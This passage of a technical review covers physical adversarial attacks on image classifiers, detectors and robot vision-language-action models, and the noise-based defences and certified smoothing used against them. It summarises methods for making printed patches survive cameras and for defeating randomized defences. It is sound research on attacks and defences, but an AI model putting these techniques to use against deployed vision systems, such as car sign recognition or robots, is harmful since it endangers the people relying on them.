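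These rates depend partly on careful manual cropping, which aligned each sign with the images used to design the stickers. With partly random cropping, the first classifier chose the target class only 70% of the time on average and the second only 60%, although they still misclassified the sign 90% and 100% of the time, respectively. Some errors were also narrow. From 5 feet away and 15° to the side, the first classifier gave "Speed Limit 45" a probability of 39% and "Stop" 30%.

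Eykholt and colleagues concluded that future defences "should not rely on physical sources of noise as protection".

### Learning what the printer and camera do

The third approach is to train a second network to imitate the printer and camera. Jan, Messou and colleagues (2019), in *Connecting the Digital and Physical World*, printed and photographed 200 images and trained a network to predict each photograph from its original file. They then computed perturbations on the predicted photographs, again averaging over changes of position, size and angle.

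They compared this method with earlier ones on 102 other ImageNet pictures, using an inkjet printer, an iPhone and normal indoor light. The target for each picture was the class to which Inception v3 gave the lowest probability. Every attack succeeded on all 102 digital files. The table gives the results for head-on photographs of the prints.

| Attack | Limit on the perturbation | Target class | Original class |
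|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary iterative attack | 30 | 0% | 69% |
| Ordinary iterative attack | 70 | 1% | 45% |
| Expectation over transformation | 30 | 78% | 3% |
| Eykholt and colleagues' method | 30 | 55% | 17% |
| Learned model of print and capture | 30 | 91% | 0% |

The limits appear to be in grey levels out of 255. More than doubling the ordinary perturbation hardly raised the rate at which it produced the target class, but preparing for distortion raised that rate from 0% to 78% at the original size. Comparing the first and third rows is the most direct test of premise 4, because the attacker had the same limit in both but prepared in only one.

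The learned model's further advantage is harder to interpret. Jan and colleagues added the perturbation to the predicted photograph, which had already lost some detail, instead of the original file. The final image could therefore differ from the original by more than 30 levels, and they suggest that the lost detail made the network easier to fool.

The attack also didn't depend much on the phone or printer. It produced the target class in 90% of photographs taken with a different phone and 97% of photographs of prints from a different, higher-resolution printer. Changing the classifier had a larger effect, reducing success to between 35% and 54% on three other networks. On the original network, turning the picture by 45° reduced the rate to 62%, compared with 33% at that angle for expectation over transformation alone.

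### What survival costs

Athalye and colleagues found that surviving a wider range of transformations generally requires a larger perturbation. The virtual objects had to fool the network from every side, and they needed changes about a hundred times as large as the flat photographs did, by the paper's measure of colour difference per pixel. Some of the adversarial images looked the same as the originals, but others had visible patterns.

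A perturbation must also be coarse enough for the camera to record and use colours that the printer can reproduce. Many attacks therefore penalise unprintable colours and abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels. *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* (2025) calls it well known that perturbations optimised only to fool a network are hard to make or fail in real conditions. Its method builds perturbations from groups of neighbouring pixels.

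An attack can also survive distortion as an adversarial patch, a perturbation that is confined to a small area but can change the pixels there by any amount. Tom Brown and colleagues introduced the patch in 2017, using expectation over transformation to design a printed image that could be placed in almost any scene. A patch is noticeable, but the attacker doesn't need to know what else will be in the picture.

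A patch designed to work in many scenes can be less effective than one designed for a single image. In *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026) designed printable patches, or decals, for the roofs of vehicles seen from the air. On 24 simulated images, a decal optimised separately for each image hid the vehicle every time, while a single decal designed for all vehicles and viewpoints succeeded on 42% of the images.

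### Whether a visible patch counts as a small perturbation

A patch of 50 by 50 pixels covers 5% of a 224 by 224 photograph. If the patch changes each value it covers by half the full range, the perturbation has a Euclidean length of 43. Changing every value in the photograph by 8 grey levels gives a length of 12. The patch's largest change to any single value is also 16 times as great, so the patch is small only in the number of pixels it covers.

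The original argument was that a camera scrambles a pattern a few grey levels deep, so printing and photographing an image protect a classifier. Stickers and patches are not faint patterns, so they don't test the claim about scrambling, but they can still be counterexamples to the conclusion about protection. Their visibility matters only if a person is likely to notice the attack and intervene. Stickers that look like graffiti may well go unnoticed, and a sticker or patch that goes unnoticed is a valid counterexample.

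The experiment by Jan and colleagues lies between these cases. Their perturbations covered the whole picture and left it recognisable, but 30 grey levels is nearly four times the common budget of 8. None of the three physical experiments tested a prepared attack within that budget. Kurakin and colleagues had already found that some unprepared perturbations of 8 levels or less survived a photograph, so preparation would probably help at that size too, though these experiments don't show how much.

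### Why digital patches fail when printed

Printed patches are often much less effective than their digital versions. Biton, Shams and colleagues (2025), in *Towards an End-to-End (E2E) Adversarial Learning and Application in the Physical World*, measured this difference for five objects, including a car, a stop sign and a cup. They used two standard attacks, each against a different detector. The detectors' average confidence in the objects was 0.97 without a patch, 0.66 with a digital patch and 0.90 with the same patch printed as a sticker. Printing removed most of the effect, even with an industrial printer that costs about $35,000.

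They identified two causes. The printer changed the colours, so 99.34% of pixels differed between the digital and printed versions. The camera also recorded the same scene differently each time, with an average of 78% of pixels changing between photographs taken 30 seconds apart under constant conditions.

These percentages overstate the problem, because they count a change of one grey level the same as a change of 100. The digital patches were also fairly weak, so they had little margin for loss. Biton and colleagues concluded that an attacker must design the patch in the physical scene. They did this by repeatedly projecting a patch onto the object, photographing it and adjusting it, which made one detector miss a cup completely. The projected patches made larger changes than the printed ones and needed a suitable surface and careful placement. But the printed turtle and the photographs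 in Jan and colleagues' study show that designing in the physical scene isn't always necessary.

### Where a patch works

A patch that works in one photograph may fail from another position. In *AdvScene*, Yuan and Zhang (2026) built three-dimensional models of real scenes from photographs, added a fixed patch and rendered it from many positions. In seven scenes where they also photographed real patches, the success rates in the rendered scenes agreed 99.30% with the real ones, compared with 93.54% for the usual method of pasting a flat patch into a picture. For close views from the side, the flat method could predict high success even though the real patch almost never worked.

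Across 87 other scenes, patches that worked from the position they were designed for often failed outside a narrow range of distances and angles. Averaging over realistic viewing geometry when designing the patches widened that range. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025) also found that printed patches weakened with distance. A detector's average precision, a combined measure of missed and false detections, rose from 60% to 85% as the camera moved back to 9 metres.

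The attack design that works best in simulation may not work best outdoors. *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (Woo and Lee, 2026) compared patches on a car's roof with strips placed on the ground around it. The strips worked best in simulation, but the roof patch, about 1.2 by 0.8 metres, worked best when printed because it stayed consistently visible. Adding simulated weather to the transformations didn't necessarily help. Preparing for a wide range of conditions weakens the attack, with no benefit in return if those conditions don't resemble the real ones.

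Not all recent tests found a large loss. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports high success rates for patches after they were printed, photographed and placed in real scenes.

### A decal with no attack in it

Any object on a car's roof can confuse a detector, even if nobody designed it to, so Shrestha and colleagues compared each adversarial decal with an ordinary decal of the same size. The adversarial decals caused four detectors to miss the vehicle in 2.9% to 6.8% of the simulated images where they had detected it before. The ordinary decal did so in 1.1% to 4.9%. Depending on the detector and the decal, the mere presence of a decal accounted for between a third and nine tenths of the attack's apparent success.

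The adversarial design mattered much more for some segmentation models, which label every pixel of an image. One missed the vehicle in 77% of images with the adversarial decal and 17% with the ordinary one. Against another, the attack's success rate in views from almost directly above fell from 69% at altitudes of 19 to 30 metres to 4% above 50 metres, where the camera can no longer pick up much of the pattern.

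Shrestha and colleagues also measured which colours their printer could produce. The printed colours were 46% less saturated than the requested ones. Designing the decal with only these colours still made it more effective against three of the six standard segmentation models, so a printer's limits don't always weaken an attack that is designed around them.

For the physical test, they put printed decals on two die-cast model vehicles and photographed them from distances that imitated a drone's view. All 21 attempts within the simulated range of altitudes failed. With so few attempts, the true success rate could be as high as 13.3% at the 95% confidence level. If the true rate were 12.1%, as in simulation, 21 independent attempts would have a 7% chance of all failing. The result suggests that printing made the attack less effective but can't establish it, and it covers only small models seen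 from nearly overhead.

### Traffic signs in commercial cars

Commercial cars don't use the classifiers researchers usually attack. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested four recent car models from leading brands in the United States. They recreated three published attacks that use stickers to hide a sign from the car. They designed each attack separately on two publicly available detectors, because they had no access to the cars' own software. Two of the cars recognised stop signs and three recognised speed limits, which gave 30 combinations of attack, detector and sign function.

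They drove past the signs at 5 miles per hour in sunlight, three times for each combination. Two of the 30 combinations succeeded on all three runs, both against the same car's stop-sign function, and the other 28 failed every time. The success rate was 6.67%, compared with the average of 51.6% that the original papers had reported for attacks on unfamiliar detectors.

Wang and colleagues suggest that the cars' memory is one reason. They showed each car a sign for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still displayed the sign. To hide a sign from such a car, an attack must succeed at every moment when the car could detect the sign. If there are ten such moments and the attack has an independent 90% chance at each, it hides the sign only 35% of the time. Under a measure that takes memory into account, the success rates of some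 attacks fell from between 50% and 90% to 6.6% or less, even when the attacker had full access to the detector.

Memory instead helps an attacker who wants a car to detect a sign that isn't there, because one success is enough. A 10% chance of success at each of ten moments gives a 65% chance overall.

But memory can't explain the different results among the four cars. The car that the attacks fooled did remember stop signs, and the only car without a memory resisted every attack. The attacks may have failed mainly because they were designed for different detectors, so their low success is weak evidence that the cars' cameras destroy adversarial perturbations.

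### Robots that follow written instructions

Researchers have also extended patch attacks to vision-language-action models, which turn a camera image and a written instruction into a robot's movements. The robot takes new pictures as it moves, so a patch has to work repeatedly, which might make these models seem harder to fool.

*Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* (2026) describes a printed patch, 18 centimetres square, that faced the camera above a real robot arm. It reduced the arm's success rate from 72% to 12% on one task and from 58% to 8% on another, with 50 trials in each condition. The baseline was ordinary runs, so part of the drop might come from having an unfamiliar object in view. A plain patch of the same size would have settled this, as the ordinary decal did for Shrestha and colleagues.

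A patch is less likely to make a robot do something specific by accident. In *TRAP*, Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) attacked models that produce an intermediate plan before they act. They told a real robot to pick up a carrot and used a printed patch on the table to redirect it to a knife. The patch changed the plan at some point in 13 of 15 trials, but the robot completed the switch to the knife in only five. When objects lay on top of the patch, as they would on a tablecloth, one version succeeded in 19 of 50 trials and a less conspicuous one in 17. In simulation, the attack succeeded 76% of the time on the same model, while a patch of random noise succeeded 0.3% of the time.

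*Enhancing Visual Task-Redirection Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models via Closed-Loop Optimization* (2026) describes a patch designed to account for how the robot's movements change what it sees. A printed version made a robot pick up a watch instead of a toy bee in eight of 15 trials, while an older attack did so in four of 15. If the two attacks were equally effective, a difference this large would arise by chance about a quarter of the time. In simulation, patches designed for one version of a robot model redirected another version at most 12% of the time.

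However, attacks may be getting better at transferring between models. *One Patch, Many Policies* (2026) reports strong results for a single patch design on five robot models, including some that the attacker had no access to.

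## Noise injection as a deliberate defence

Premise 5 is that deliberately added noise would protect a classifier. Adding noise to an adversarial image restores the correct label mostly when the attack has stopped just past the decision boundary. But an engineer can also train the network on noisy images until it handles them well, or add noise inside the network.

### Where and when noise enters a network

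An engineer can add noise to the input image, to the activations of hidden layers, or to the weights. Noise can also come from the hardware, for example from a processor that makes small arithmetic errors because its voltage is too low. If noise is added only during training, the finished network always gives the same answer for the same image, whereas with noise in use, the network draws new random noise for each classification. Many defences add noise both in training and in use.

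Dziedzic and Krishnan found that disturbances of any kind gave almost no protection against adaptive attacks unless the network had trained with them. When they added noise to the weights of a CIFAR-10 network, they saw no gain in robustness at a standard deviation of 0.01. At 0.02, a network trained without noise could only guess. After training with the noise, the network still worked at 0.07 and was more robust, though less accurate on clean images. Adding noise before every convolutional layer worked better than adding it only at the input or only in the internal layers.

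### Smoothing, moving and hiding

Noise could raise a network's robust accuracy in three ways. It could smooth the learned function, so that the scores change more slowly around each image and the boundary moves further away. It could move an adversarial image off the point the attacker tuned it for. Or it could hide the gradient, so that the attacker fails to find a perturbation that would have worked. Only the first two make a network more robust. Hiding the gradient leaves the adversarial examples where they were, so a better search will find them.

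For a linear classifier, the smoothing effect of noise in training is easy to calculate. Suppose training matches the score w·x to a target y, and every image carries Gaussian noise n with standard deviation σ. Then

average of (w·(x + n) − y)² = (w·x − y)² + σ²‖w‖²

where ‖w‖ is the Euclidean length of the weights. The extra term is a penalty on large weights, like the one that reduces boundary tilting.

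This is an inefficient way to become robust. The noise typically shifts the score by σ‖w‖, while an attacker's perturbation of length r shifts it by r‖w‖, so the noise needs a standard deviation of r in every pixel value to have the same effect. Changing every value of a CIFAR-10 image by 8 grey levels produces a perturbation of length 1.74. By Ford and colleagues' formula, a network with a flat boundary at that distance would classify 90% of noisy copies correctly even at σ = 1.36, which is more than the full range of a pixel value. Adversarial training is more efficient because all its perturbations point in harmful directions.

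Hiding the gradient takes much less noise. If each draw of noise changes the gradient's direction, an attacker who follows a single gradient tunes the perturbation to noise that the network will never draw again. The attack fails, and measured robustness rises even if the decision boundary hasn't moved. An attacker can recover whatever direction the gradients share by averaging them over many draws.

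### Early random defences and their scores

In *Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization*, Cihang Xie and colleagues (2018) enlarged each ImageNet picture to a random size and padded it with blank pixels at random positions. Under the strongest attack they tried, the network still correctly classified 32.8% of the images it had originally got right.

In *Towards Robust Neural Networks via Random Self-Ensemble* (2018), Liu, Cheng and colleagues added a noise layer before every convolutional layer, during both training and use, and averaged the predictions over several random draws of the noise. Gu and Rigazio had already tried adding noise to every layer, but without training the network with it. Liu and colleagues reported 86% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under an attack that left an unprotected network below 10% and the best earlier defence at 48%.

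He, Rakin and Fan (2019) made the amount of noise a trainable parameter. Their method, parametric noise injection, replaces each weight w with w + αη, where η is random noise and α is its scale, learned separately for each layer. Noise makes clean images harder to classify, so ordinary training would tend to shrink α. They therefore combined the method with adversarial training. They reported that the combination was 6.8 percentage points more accurate than adversarial training alone on attacked images and 1.1 points more accurate on clean ones.

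The *Barrage of Random Transforms*, a defence by Raff, Sylvester and colleagues (2019), draws several transformations from a large collection, such as blurs, colour changes and added noise, and applies them in random order with random settings. On ImageNet, they reported accuracy under attack up to 24 times that of earlier work.

### Obfuscated gradients

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences that a leading conference had just accepted. It calls a gradient obfuscated if it no longer usefully guides the attacker. A defence can cause this by adding randomness, by using an operation such as rounding that has no usable gradient, or by making the computation so long that the gradient vanishes or explodes. The attacker can get around rounding by running the real operation forwards and substituting a smooth approximation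 when computing the gradient, and around randomness by using expectation over transformation.

Seven of the nine defences relied on obfuscated gradients. The new attacks broke six of these completely and the seventh partly. Accuracy with random resizing and padding fell from 32.8% to 0%. Adversarial training was one of the two defences that did not rely on obfuscated gradients.

Random self-ensembles lost less accuracy. Dziedzic and Krishnan found that averaging the gradient over ten noise draws lowered the accuracy of a network with such noise layers by about 10% compared with the standard iterative attack, and that more draws added little. They concluded that the noise does obfuscate the gradient, but that averaging alone doesn't recover a fully useful one. The 10% loss is larger than the 6.8 points that He and colleagues gained over adversarial training, so a gain of that size needs testing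 against an attack that averages gradients.

The usual averaging attack may be too weak a test of randomised defences. Sitawarin, Golan-Strieb and Wagner (2022) built the strongest stacked-transformation defence they could for a ten-class subset of ImageNet. The averaging attack reduced its accuracy by 19%, and an improved attack reduced it by 83%.

Yue Gao, Shumailov and colleagues (2022) found in *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses* that many random defences have so little randomness that an ordinary iterative attack defeats them without any averaging. They also describe a trade-off. Random resizing can undo an attack only if the network responds differently to different sizes of the same picture. Training the network to give the same answer at every size can recover the accuracy that resizing loses on clean images, but the network then tends to give the same wrong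 answer to every version of an adversarial image.

### Attackers who can try again

*Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) describes another drawback of noise injection. If a network draws new noise for every classification, an attacker can submit the same image repeatedly until one draw produces the error.

Average robust accuracy isn't enough to predict how a noise-based defence would hold up against an attacker who can retry. Suppose the accuracy is 80%. If every adversarial image fools the network on 20% of noise draws, an attacker who submits the same image ten times has an 89% chance of succeeding at least once. If instead one image in five fools it on every draw and the others never do, resubmitting an image doesn't help. Whether retrying is possible depends on the use, since a spam filter may allow thousands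 of attempts and a border check may allow only one.

### Training with noise and then removing it

Adding noise only during training avoids these problems, because the finished network is not random. Sutton and colleagues tested this on nine pairs of CIFAR-10 classes, with a separate network for each pair. They drew the noise for each pixel value uniformly between −a and a, on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1. They then applied the single-gradient attack from their comparison with random perturbations, up to a Euclidean length of 5. The table shows their test results, averaged over the nine pairs.

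| Largest noise per value (a) | Clean accuracy | Correct images the attack could flip | Average length of a successful attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | 93.3% | 90.0% | 0.91 |
| 0.1 | 92.3% | 94.2% | 0.51 |
| 0.5 | 88.6% | 93.3% | 0.82 |
| 1 | 84.1% | 90.2% | 1.01 |

The strongest noise reduced accuracy by nine points but left the share of vulnerable images almost unchanged. Noise drawn from a ball instead of a cube gave similar results. Successful attacks needed larger perturbations as the noise increased from 0.1 to 1, but Sutton and colleagues warn that this may be a selection effect. The images nearest the decision boundary are the easiest to attack, but a less accurate network is also most likely to misclassify them without an attack, which removes them from the average.

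The experiment is weaker evidence against noise injection than it looks. A length of 5 is about ten times the usual Euclidean budget on CIFAR-10, so the share of vulnerable images would barely change even if the network became more robust to small perturbations. The lengths are also only upper limits on the distance to the decision boundary, so the drop from 0.91 to 0.51 could mean that light noise moved the boundary closer, or that it made the gradient more useful for finding it.

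Stalder, Grewe and colleagues (2026) report a more favourable result in *A combination of noise and bilateral filters*. They trained a CIFAR-10 network with Gaussian noise of about 46 grey levels and kept adding the noise at test time. Under an attack with a Euclidean budget of 0.51, accuracy rose from 1.3% to 49.6%, while clean accuracy fell from 74.5% to 68.5%. However, the attack didn't average over the noise, so some of the gain could come from the noise hiding the gradients. In an early control experiment, Goodfellow and colleagues trained on random changes but tested without them, and found almost no benefit.

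### Arithmetic errors from a low voltage

In *Faults That Fortify*, Omidi, Tahmasivand and colleagues (2026) used hardware errors as the noise. They caused these errors by lowering a graphics processor's voltage from 1.031 volts to as little as 0.806 throughout training, which also cut its power use by 34% to 39%. Nearly all the errors affected the fine digits of a number, not its overall scale. They were so small that running a trained network at the low voltage hardly changed its accuracy.

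They trained three small networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10 in this way and attacked them with 100 steps of projected gradient descent. The networks ran at normal voltage during the attack, so there was no randomness to average over. The networks trained with undervolting were more accurate at every perturbation budget where either version classified any images correctly. This also held when both versions were adversarially trained, though the gain was noticeably smaller for MobileNetV3, the deepest of the three.

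This result is puzzling because errors too small to affect a finished network would have to add up to a large effect over training. Omidi and colleagues suggest that the errors act as a mild regulariser. The paired networks shared their random seeds and settings, but a tiny arithmetic difference early in training can lead to quite different final weights. Repeating the comparison over many seeds, with equal-sized software errors as a control, would show whether the undervolting itself is responsible. Testing with an attack that doesn't rely on gradients would also help, since even a deterministic network can have near-zero gradients.

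### Noise followed by a filter

Stalder and colleagues' main proposal is to add noise to the image and then remove some of it with a bilateral filter. Like a blur, this filter averages neighbouring pixels, but it gives little weight to those of a very different colour, so edges stay sharp.

The argument for combining noise with a filter depends on the shape of the region of errors around an image. If the errors form thin filaments, noise will probably knock an adversarial image out of them, but it won't help if the errors form a thick ball. A filter pulls the image back towards the clean original, which works if the errors are far from the original but not if a filament reaches close to it. To defeat both defences, an attacker needs a region that is thick and close to the original. The argument assumes a filter that leaves clean images unchanged, which no real filter does.

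They tested the parts separately on CIFAR-10, with a perturbation budget of about 8/255. The table compares a 10-step attack that ignores the randomness with a 50-step attack that averages over two random draws. "Extra filtering" means applying the filter 50 times instead of 10 when the network is in use.

| Network | Clean accuracy | 10 steps, no averaging | 50 steps, averaging over 2 draws |
|---|---|---|---|
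| Undefended | 74.5% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| Filter | 69.0% | 1.0% | 1.2% |
| Noise | 68.5% | 25.5% | 12.0% |
| Noise, then filter | 67.9% | 36.5% | 18.9% |
| Noise, then extra filtering | 67.4% | 47.3% | 30.8% |
| Fast adversarial training | 71.0% | 48.1% | 40.3% |

The lower scores in the last column are only partly due to averaging. The adversarially trained network has no noise, yet its accuracy fell by 8 points, presumably because the attack took more steps. The networks with noise lost 13 to 18 points. Two draws are very few, so a more thorough attack might lower their scores further.

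Noise looked best against an attack that seeks the smallest perturbation, where the network with extra filtering reached 56.6% and the adversarially trained one reached 20.9%. This fits the earlier evidence that noise mainly undoes attacks that stop just past the decision boundary.

### Comparison with the best adversarially trained models

The strongest results come from combining noise and filtering with full adversarial training. Stalder and colleagues tested these models at a perturbation size of 8/255, using AutoAttack and a version of it that averages over the noise. All the models in the table had adversarial training.

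| Model | Synthetic training images | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack | AutoAttack with averaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 1 million | 87.44% | 58.28% | not needed |
| Small, noise and filter | 1 million | 86.32% | 67.24% | 62.36% |
| Medium | 20 million | 90.12% | 64.40% | not needed |
| Medium, noise and filter | 20 million | 90.52% | 73.08% | 70.9% |
| Large, noise and filter | 50 million | 90.12% | 74.32% | 73.00% |
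| Best without noise | 500 million | 93.68% | 73.71% | not needed |

Stalder and colleagues report that their large model beats the previous best by 0.6 points. That lead holds only against the attack that does not account for the noise. When the attack averages over the noise, the large model is 0.7 points behind. It is also 3.6 points less accurate on clean images, though it needed only about 35% of the training computation. The small and medium models' gains of 4 to 6.5 points remained under the averaging attack, which is the best evidence here that noise can improve adversarial training.

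Some of that gain may still come from hidden gradients. Stalder and colleagues designed an attack that leaves out the noise and uses only the filtered image, reasoning that the noise averages to zero. This attack eliminated the unusually large advantage at big perturbations, and they suspect that the filter had been masking the gradient. An advantage of at least 5.5 points remained at the standard budget. But leaving out the noise is only an approximation, because neither the filter nor the network is linear, and the average output for noisy images can differ from the output for a noiseless one.

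The gain looks smaller in another group's reproduction. In *DIGN*, Ye, Wang and Zhou (2026) trained the small model with noise and filtering on the same number of synthetic images and averaged the attack over 20 draws. The model's robust accuracy was 59.40%, only about a point above the 58.28% that Stalder and colleagues reported without noise. The two groups trained and tested separately, so the difference between their results could have other causes.

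### Gradients that point in different directions

Ye and colleagues build their own defence on an adversarially trained network, whose weights they freeze. They insert a tiny network before each activation function, increasing the total number of weights by about 6%. They then train only these added networks, using adversarial images with Gaussian noise of about 25 grey levels. In use, the full network adds fresh noise, filters the image 50 times and makes a single prediction.

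On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, this raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 46.99% to 76.11%, with almost no change in clean accuracy. The attack averaged over 20 draws. A small network trained without extra images therefore outscored the best adversarially trained model in the table above, which used 500 million synthetic images. On CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with a hundred classes, accuracy rose from 23.20% to 46.16%.

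Noise alone did not have this effect. Adding it to the frozen network lowered robust accuracy to 39.04%, and training a whole network with noise from the start gave 45.95%. The additions raised robust accuracy to 69.99%, and the filter accounted for the rest of the increase.

The additions have their clearest effect on the gradient. Ye and colleagues computed the gradient for the same image under different draws of noise and compared the directions. With noise alone, the average cosine similarity was 0.43, so the gradients largely agreed. With the trained additions and no filter, it was 0.00095, so there was almost no agreement.

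This makes averaging very inefficient. If all the gradients have about the same length and an average similarity of c, then the average of K gradients has a similarity to the true average of about

√(cK / (1 − c + cK))

For K = 20, this is 0.97 with noise alone but only 0.14 with the additions. Reaching 0.9 would take about 6 draws with noise alone and 4,500 with the additions. An iterative attack also combines gradients across its steps, so 20 draws per step may work better than these figures suggest. Still, the attack followed directions that were mostly noise.

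Two other findings suggest that hidden gradients explain much of the score. When Ye and colleagues turned off the noise at test time in the version without a filter, robust accuracy fell by more than 30 points to 37.38%, below that of the original network. The attacks on noiseless networks differed slightly, but hardly enough to explain so large a drop. An attack with a Euclidean budget of 0.5 also probably failed to find a useful direction, since it reduced accuracy only from 82.31% to 82.22%, while the same attack brought the original network down to 58.18%.

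Three tests make it less likely that the defence held up simply because the attack's gradient failed. With the filter, raising the number of draws per step from 5 to 30 lowered accuracy under a 20-step attack only from 80.49% to 79.67%, whereas without the filter accuracy kept falling. Accuracy was 75.69% under an attack that used only the output scores, with up to 5,000 queries each averaging 20 predictions, and 75.81% against perturbations computed with the noise off and tested with it on. But noise also misleads an attacker who compares scores. A stronger test would use thousands of draws per step on a small set of images. Until someone runs it, 76.11% is better read as accuracy against a particular attack than as proof that noise has overtaken adversarial training.

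### Attackers who see only the scores

Hiding information can be a reasonable aim if the attacker cannot inspect the network and must learn from its answers. The attacker can submit an image and a slightly altered copy, and keep the alteration if it lowers the score of the correct class. Suppose an alteration lowers the score by 0.01, and the defender adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to every score. The attacker then judges the alteration correctly only 53% of the time. Submitting each image 200 times and averaging the scores raises this to 84%, but takes 400 queries for one comparison.

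*Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues, 2026) measured how plain noise affects attackers limited to 1,000 queries per image. The table shows how often three attacks fooled a CIFAR-10 network. The first two can change every pixel value slightly, and the third changes only a few pixels.

| Defence | Square attack | Sign attack | Few-pixel attack |
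|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.38% | 98.97% | 79.78% |
| Noise of 0.01 in the input | 80.52% | 66.49% | 82.9% |
| Noise of 1.0 in the raw scores | 64.09% | 38.83% | 68.6% |
| Misleading scores, no noise | 30.71% | 14.53% | 38.59% |

Noise lowered the success of the first two attacks and reduced clean accuracy by about 1 point or less. On an ImageNet network, however, the square attack still succeeded 83% of the time with either kind of noise. None of these attacks averaged over the noise, and attacks that did could succeed more often. Javeri and colleagues tested averaging against three other defences, but not against plain noise.

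The last row is their own defence, which is not random. It adjusts the reported probabilities to lead the attacker in a wrong direction without changing the predicted class. The adjustment is the same every time, so averaging can't remove it. But because the predicted class never changes, the decision boundary doesn't move, and an adversarial image prepared on a substitute network will work exactly as well as before.

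## What added noise can guarantee

Defences that add noise have usually been tested only against particular attacks. Randomized smoothing also adds noise, but it comes with a proof that no perturbation within a given distance, calculated for each image, can change the answer, however much the attacker knows. It provides the best support for premise 5, although the guaranteed distances are short.

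### A vote over noisy copies

Randomized smoothing turns any classifier, called the base classifier, into a new one, called the smoothed classifier. The smoothed classifier makes many copies of the image, adds fresh Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every value of each copy, and answers with the class that the base classifier chooses most often. Earlier defences had also averaged over noisy predictions, but without a guarantee. Mathias Lecuyer and colleagues proved the first guarantee, and Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved the strongest possible one for Gaussian noise in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019).

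Suppose the base classifier gives the leading class to a share pA of all possible noisy copies, and the runner-up to a share pB. No perturbation with a Euclidean length below

R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

can then change the vote. R is called the certified radius. It grows with the strength of the noise and with the lead of the winning class.

If σ is 0.5, pA is 0.9 and pB is 0.1, then Φ⁻¹(pA) is 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(pB) is −1.28, so R is 0.25 × 2.56, or about 0.64. A perturbation of that length could change a single value by 163 grey levels. Spread evenly over a 224 by 224 colour image, it would change each value by only about 0.4 grey levels. On a CIFAR-10 image, which has far fewer values, it would change each one by 2.9.

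### Why no perturbation within the radius succeeds

In the two-class case, an attacker who adds a perturbation δ to an image also shifts the distribution of its noisy copies by δ. If δ is small compared with the spread of the noise, the original and shifted distributions overlap heavily, so the base classifier's predictions on the original distribution limit its possible predictions on the shifted one.

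The worst case is a base classifier whose errors all lie where the move makes them count most. A standard result in statistics, the Neyman–Pearson lemma, shows that these errors fill everything beyond a flat boundary at right angles to δ. The leading class's share of the vote after the move is then

Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − ‖δ‖/σ)

where ‖δ‖ is the length of the perturbation. In the example, a perturbation of length 0.3 can lower the share from 90% to 75% but no further. Only at a length of 0.64 could it reach 50%, where the vote might change.

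Ford and colleagues used the same relation to estimate how close a network's errors are, but they had to assume that the boundary was nearly flat. The proof here needs no assumption about the base classifier, because a flat boundary is the worst case. Cohen and colleagues also showed that nobody can certify a longer perturbation from the vote shares alone, because some base classifier with the same shares would fail.

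If the base classifier is linear with two classes, voting never changes its answer, and R is the true distance to its flat boundary. Voting helps when the base classifier has thin regions of error close to an image, because most noisy copies fall outside them even if the attacked image is inside one. For a large radius, the base classifier must also classify very noisy images accurately, which it usually has to be trained to do.

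### Estimating the vote

Nobody can compute pA exactly for a neural network. Cohen and colleagues used 100 noisy copies to guess the leading class and another 100,000 to find a lower bound on its share of the votes, with at most a 0.1% chance of certifying too large a radius. They assumed that the runner-up received all the remaining votes. Certifying each ImageNet image took 110 seconds.

The number of copies limits the radius that can be certified. Even if the network gives all 100,000 the same label, pA could still be slightly below 1, so the largest radius it is possible to certify is about 3.8σ. Certifying a radius of 5σ would take about 24 million copies.

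*LipNeXt* (2026) describes networks whose structure limits how fast their output can change, which gives a guarantee without sampling. The paper scales these networks to a billion parameters and argues that a 0.1% chance of a false certificate is too high for security-critical uses. That objection seems less serious than the amount of computation sampling needs, because when all 100,000 copies agree, reducing the chance to one in a million lowers the largest radius only from 3.8σ to about 3.6σ.

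In everyday use, the classifier needs fewer copies because it only has to find the winning class. Cohen and colleagues' classifier took 0.15 seconds to make a prediction with 100 copies. It abstains if the vote is too close, which happened for 12% of ordinary ImageNet images with 100 copies and 1% with 10,000. An attacker can exploit this by using a perturbation just inside the certified radius to make the vote nearly tied. The guarantee rules out a change in the true majority, but it doesn't ensure that a small sample will produce an answer.

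### The price of stronger noise

Stronger noise allows a larger radius but hides more of the picture. Sun, Mao and Vechev measured this on CIFAR-10 in *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025), using the same networks at three noise levels and 10,000 copies per image. The table shows certified accuracy, the share of images that the vote classifies correctly with a certified radius of at least the given length.

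| Noise (σ) | Radius 0 | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 | Radius 1.5 | Radius 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 86.6% | 57.0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 73.5% | 49.5% | 28.6% | 11.2% | 0% |
| 1.0 | 48.0% | 32.2% | 19.3% | 10.3% | 4.9% |

The zeros come from the limit on sampling. With 10,000 copies it is 3.2σ, or 0.8 for the weakest noise.

No single noise level is best at every radius, so Sun and colleagues choose one for each image. The proof still holds if the chosen level stays the same throughout the certified region. To ensure this, they choose the level with a second smoothed classifier, certify that choice as well as the image's label, and use the smaller of the two radii. They formalised their proofs in Lean, a computer proof checker. Certifying an image took 22.6 seconds instead of 14.1.

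### Large images and many small changes

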